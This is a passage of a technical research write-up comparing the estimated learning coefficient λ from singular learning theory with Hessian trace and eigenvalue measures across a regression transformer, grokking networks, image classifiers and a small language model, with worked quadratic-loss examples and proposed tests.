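Hoogland and colleagues have already compared estimated λ with curvature in this regression transformer, though they tracked only the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue. At times λ and the curvature measures moved in opposite directions, as they also did in a network learning modular addition. In a small language model and some image classifiers, λ levelled off late in training while the trace kept changing. These runs show that estimated λ is not equivalent to the trace, but they do not yet show that higher-order degeneracy explains the difference.

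### A regression transformer

The network solves linear regression problems from examples in its input, with a new problem in every sequence. Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ at checkpoints throughout training and smoothed the curve. They marked a stage boundary wherever the curve's slope against the logarithm of the step number came close to zero. The boundaries fell at about 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000 steps. Runs with five different seeds gave much the same stages.

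The trace and largest eigenvalue came from a single batch of 1,024 sequences at each checkpoint. From the second stage on, the measures moved as follows.

| Training steps | Estimated λ | Trace and largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to about 20,000 | Rises | Rise |
| About 20,000 to 40,000 | Rises | Fall |
| 40,000 to about 120,000 | Falls | Fall |
| After about 120,000 | Falls | Rise |

The researchers report that the Hessian measures miss three of the four stage boundaries. They attribute this to a few very steep directions that dominate both measures and hide finer changes.

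The comparison favours λ from the start, because λ defines the boundaries. Two of them, at 1,000 and 40,000 steps, have independent support because they are clearly visible in the loss. The Hessian measures must therefore miss at least one change that the loss curve shows. The boundary at 126,000 steps is less secure, since the main changes in the network continue on both sides of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers have so far matched changes in λ to known events only after training, and have not predicted a transition in advance.

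Curvature may also reflect a change that λ does not. The trace starts to fall at step 20,000, but the λ curve shows no change there. Hoogland and colleagues report that near the end of the second stage, the embeddings begin to lose singular values and several attention heads settle into patterns that don't depend on the input. Either change might explain the fall in the trace, but its timing would need to be checked against step 20,000.

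### The same pattern on a quadratic loss

A purely quadratic loss can reproduce the whole sequence. On such a loss, estimated λ is half a soft count of the Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold, so it responds to the many moderate directions, while the trace and the largest eigenvalue respond mostly to the few steep ones.

Suppose a network has 10 steep directions and 1,000 gentle ones, and the threshold is 1, which is at the upper end of the likely range for this experiment.

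| Point in training | Curvature of the steep directions | Curvature of the gentle directions | Trace | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 0.1 | 600 | 50 |
| After both rise | 100 | 0.2 | 1,200 | 88 |
| After λ rises and the trace falls | 60 | 0.3 | 900 | 120 |
| After both fall | 40 | 0.2 | 600 | 88 |
| After λ falls and the trace rises | 80 | 0.1 | 900 | 50 |

The exact learning coefficient is 505 in every row because all 1,010 directions stay quadratic and only the sizes of the curvatures change. The divergences in the regression transformer are therefore evidence against substituting the trace or the largest eigenvalue for estimated λ, but they are compatible with a purely quadratic loss.

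The late stages are still a promising place to look for higher-order degeneracy. In the third and fourth stages, many weights in the final normalisation layer and the output layer that follows it shrink to zero. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in λ, because the output stops depending on many parameters. The two sets of weights multiply each other, so where both are zero, the loss behaves like x²y² at the origin, where the Hessian is zero.

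To find out whether this matters, the researchers would need to compute the full Hessian spectrum on the same data as the λ estimates, at checkpoints before and after steps 20,000, 40,000 and 120,000. If the soft count rose and fell with estimated λ, curvature would be a sufficient explanation. If the two diverged only as the normalisation weights collapsed, that would be much better evidence for degeneracy.

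### Grokking in modular addition

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly starts to generalise. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, by Ben Cullen, Sergio Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, describes grokking as a move from a solution with higher λ to one with lower λ.

Cullen and colleagues trained networks to add two numbers modulo a prime p. In the main experiment p is 53, giving 2,809 possible pairs, and the standard setup uses 40% of them, or about 1,123, for training. Each number is encoded as a list of 52 zeros and a single 1, so the network has 106 inputs. It has 53 outputs and 1,024 hidden neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the inputs. They trained this network from 100 random seeds and averaged the results.

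Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once. Estimated λ and the Hessian trace both peaked before the network generalised, then fell together as accuracy on new pairs improved. After accuracy on new pairs levelled off, λ continued to fall until it reached a plateau, while the trace began to rise.

Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay continues to simplify the network after it has generalised, without changing its answers. On this reading, fewer directions affect the output, which lowers λ, but the remaining directions become steeper, which raises the trace.

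A rough scaling argument makes this plausible. Suppose N neurons contribute equally to a given output. Each neuron's contribution is an output weight times the square of a sum of input weights, so it scales as the cube of the weights. For the total to stay fixed, each weight must scale as N^(−1/3), which makes the sum of squared weights proportional to N^(1/3). At a perfect fit, the trace is a sum of squared first derivatives and scales as N^(−1/3). If an eighth as many neurons produce the same output, the sum of squared weights halves and the trace doubles. Weight decay therefore favors using fewer neurons, which reduces the number of curved directions but increases the curvature along those that remain.

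A fixed weight penalty adds the same amount to every Hessian eigenvalue throughout training, so its curvature cannot explain the rise. With a coefficient of 0.00001 and 162,816 parameters, it would add a constant 1.6 to the trace here. The penalty's contribution is worth checking because it dominated the Hessian trace of an image model in *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability* (2024).

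A direct test would be to switch off weight decay after the network has generalised. If Cullen and colleagues are right, λ should then stop falling and the trace should stop rising, or both changes should at least slow down. They tracked λ in runs with different amounts of weight decay throughout, but changing weight decay from the start also affects when the network generalises.

The sampler settings could explain both the agreement and the divergence. With nβ = 30 and γ = 5, the threshold is an eigenvalue of about 0.17. When nearly all eigenvalues are well below the threshold, estimated λ is roughly three times the trace, so the two must move together. They can move apart once some eigenvalues exceed the threshold. For example, in an exactly quadratic loss, replacing 1,000 directions of curvature 0.05 with 100 directions of curvature 1 raises the trace from 50 to 100 but lowers estimated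 λ from 115 to 43.

Cullen and colleagues found that higher learning rates shortened the delay before generalisation and lowered the peak in λ. They connect this to a bias away from sharper solutions with higher λ. The result does not distinguish between the two accounts, because large steps exclude sharp minima directly.

### Two formulas in the wrong order

The paper's theoretical part gives formulas for λ in the memorising and generalising solutions. When evaluated with the numbers from the main experiment, these formulas contradict the explanation of grokking.

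The memorising formula assumes that the input weights have barely moved from their random starting values and counts only each neuron's 53 output weights, so λ is at most ½ × 53 × 1,024 = 27,136.

The generalising formula also counts the input weights. Each neuron has 106 input weights and 53 output weights, which makes 159 directions. One is subtracted because scaling up the input weights can cancel scaling down the output weights. With 158 directions for each of the 1,024 neurons, λ is ½ × 158 × 1,024 = 80,896.

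So the generalising solution has about three times the λ of the memorising one, though it is supposed to have less. Cullen and colleagues call the larger number a reference value for a generic solution and acknowledge that trained networks may have a lower λ. The claimed order then depends on how far the trained network departs from the generic case.

One way to reconcile the formulas is to suppose that the final network uses fewer neurons. The paper allows for this by replacing the width with the number of distinct active neurons, each of which adds 79 to λ. The total drops below 27,136 only if at most 343 of the 1,024 neurons are active. The real limit may be lower because the formula leaves out inactive neurons, and a neuron whose weights are all zero can still raise λ by up to about 26 through higher-order terms.

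This is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. The final estimate of λ grew in proportion to the network's width, even though networks of every width generalised. Cullen and colleagues take this to mean that a wide network's solution is consistent with the generic case, and that the network is not just a narrow one with redundant neurons added. If so, the full-width formula applies and the order is wrong. Both results could hold if the active fraction stayed roughly constant and below a third at every width, and counting the active neurons would show whether it did.

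The other way is to treat the input weights consistently by counting every weight in both solutions, because the λ estimator moves them all. At a perfect fit, the Hessian rank of a squared-error loss cannot exceed the number of errors in the loss, one for each output of each training pair. With 1,123 pairs and 53 outputs there are 59,519 errors, so half the rank is at most about 29,760. A memorising network and a generic generalising one could both reach this limit, in which case they would tie.

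By the same limit, half the rank cannot reach 80,896 in this experiment. Even with all 2,809 pairs in the training set, it could not exceed about 74,400. The generalising formula assumes that the data can distinguish all the quadratic functions the network might compute. Inputs with a single 1 in each half cannot do this, because many different quadratic functions agree on every possible pair.

Alternatively, one could compute λ for both solutions over the output weights alone, holding the input weights fixed. λ is then ½ × 53 times the number of linearly independent hidden features. Random input weights give 1,024 such features, so λ is 27,136. Networks that generalise on modular addition often learn periodic features. If each neuron's input weights follow sine waves of a single frequency, squaring the weighted sums gives at most 209 independent features, however many neurons there are,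 so λ is at most about 5,540. The generalising solution then has the lower λ, as the grokking story requires, but this calculation leaves out weights that the sampler moves.

Both formulas are half the rank of a matrix of first or second derivatives. Neither includes higher-order degeneracy, so even if the order were correct, the theory would support counting curved directions as much as it supports singular learning theory. The absolute size of the estimates can't distinguish between the two accounts either, because changing the sampler's settings on the same trained network changed the estimates by orders of magnitude.

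Measuring the spectrum is feasible. The full Hessian would take up about 106 gigabytes in single precision, but near a perfect fit its nonzero eigenvalues match those of a smaller matrix built from the first derivatives. That matrix is 59,519 by 59,519 and takes up about 14 gigabytes. Comparing the soft count with estimated λ at the peak, just after generalisation and at the end would show whether the loss of curved directions accounts for the fall.

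### Image classifiers and a small language model

Saghir and colleagues measured both quantities at every epoch while training image classifiers. They found the opposite late divergence, with λ levelling off while the trace kept falling. A quadratic loss could also produce this pattern. As a classifier becomes more confident, its loss often flattens in many directions at once. Halving every eigenvalue halves the trace, but when a direction's curvature falls from 100 to 50 times the threshold, its contribution to λ drops only from 0.495 to 0.49. Testing this explanation would require the eigenvalues near the threshold in the epochs after λ levelled off.

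Wang and colleagues appear to have published the only comparison that follows both measures through a language model's training. Their model has two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues had already used λ to divide the training of the same kind of model into stages. In the first 900 steps, the model learns which token tends to follow which, and from then until step 6,500 it learns common phrases. By step 17,000 it has built an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence by looking back at its first occurrence. This circuit develops in two stages, with the boundary at step 8,500.

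The Hessian trace shows the boundaries at 900 and 8,500 steps but not the one at 6,500, where λ starts to fall. After step 17,000, λ mostly stops rising while the trace keeps rising. The trace of the Fisher matrix has a similar shape, but this adds little independent support because the two matrices are closely related.

Wang and colleagues treat the differences as tentative evidence that λ captures something the trace does not. Their interpretation is reasonable, but steep directions alone could explain the late divergence. The largest eigenvalue reached about 5,000 during training. If the eigenvalue in one direction rose from 1,000 to 5,000, it would add 4,000 to the trace but less than 0.004 to estimated λ, with either threshold reported for Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer model.

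Their attempt to measure the Hessian rank could not test this, partly because the cutoffs were so high. One version counted only eigenvalues above 500, and the other used a cutoff of 7% of the largest eigenvalue. The thresholds in Hoogland and colleagues' λ estimates were between about 5 and 9. The cutoff of 500 therefore left out nearly all the directions of moderate curvature that affect λ, which may be why the rank barely changed early in training.

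A soft count at the sampler's own threshold would be more useful. Wang and colleagues approximated their cutoff with a polynomial and estimated the result from products of the Hessian with random vectors. The same method should work better for a soft count, because a polynomial fits a smooth curve more easily than a sudden jump. Partly trained networks are not at minima, so their Hessians can have negative eigenvalues, which would need care. The quadratic formula fails if any negative eigenvalue is larger in magnitude than the threshold, because the pull towards the trained weights is then too weak to keep the sampler near them.

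The trace of the whole model is the sum of the traces of its parts, so it could also be used to find where the late rise comes from. In the final stage, changes in λ and the trace were correlated for individual attention heads, although the two measures moved apart for the whole model. The rise may therefore come from weights outside the heads, such as the embeddings. Calculating the trace of those weights separately would test this.

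Separate studies have measured curvature and degeneracy in larger language models. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) computes the largest Hessian eigenvalue at pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, to validate a cheaper estimate of sharpness. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies singular learning theory to Pythia models at checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 steps. It leaves out later checkpoints because the original training runs seem to have become unstable.

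Matching the two series on Pythia-14M would take little compute as a first step, but the largest eigenvalue is a poor measure to compare. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* describes how it depends partly on the learning rate in language models. A change in the learning-rate schedule could therefore make it diverge from λ even if the number of curved directions stayed the same. The trace and the soft count at those checkpoints would be more informative.
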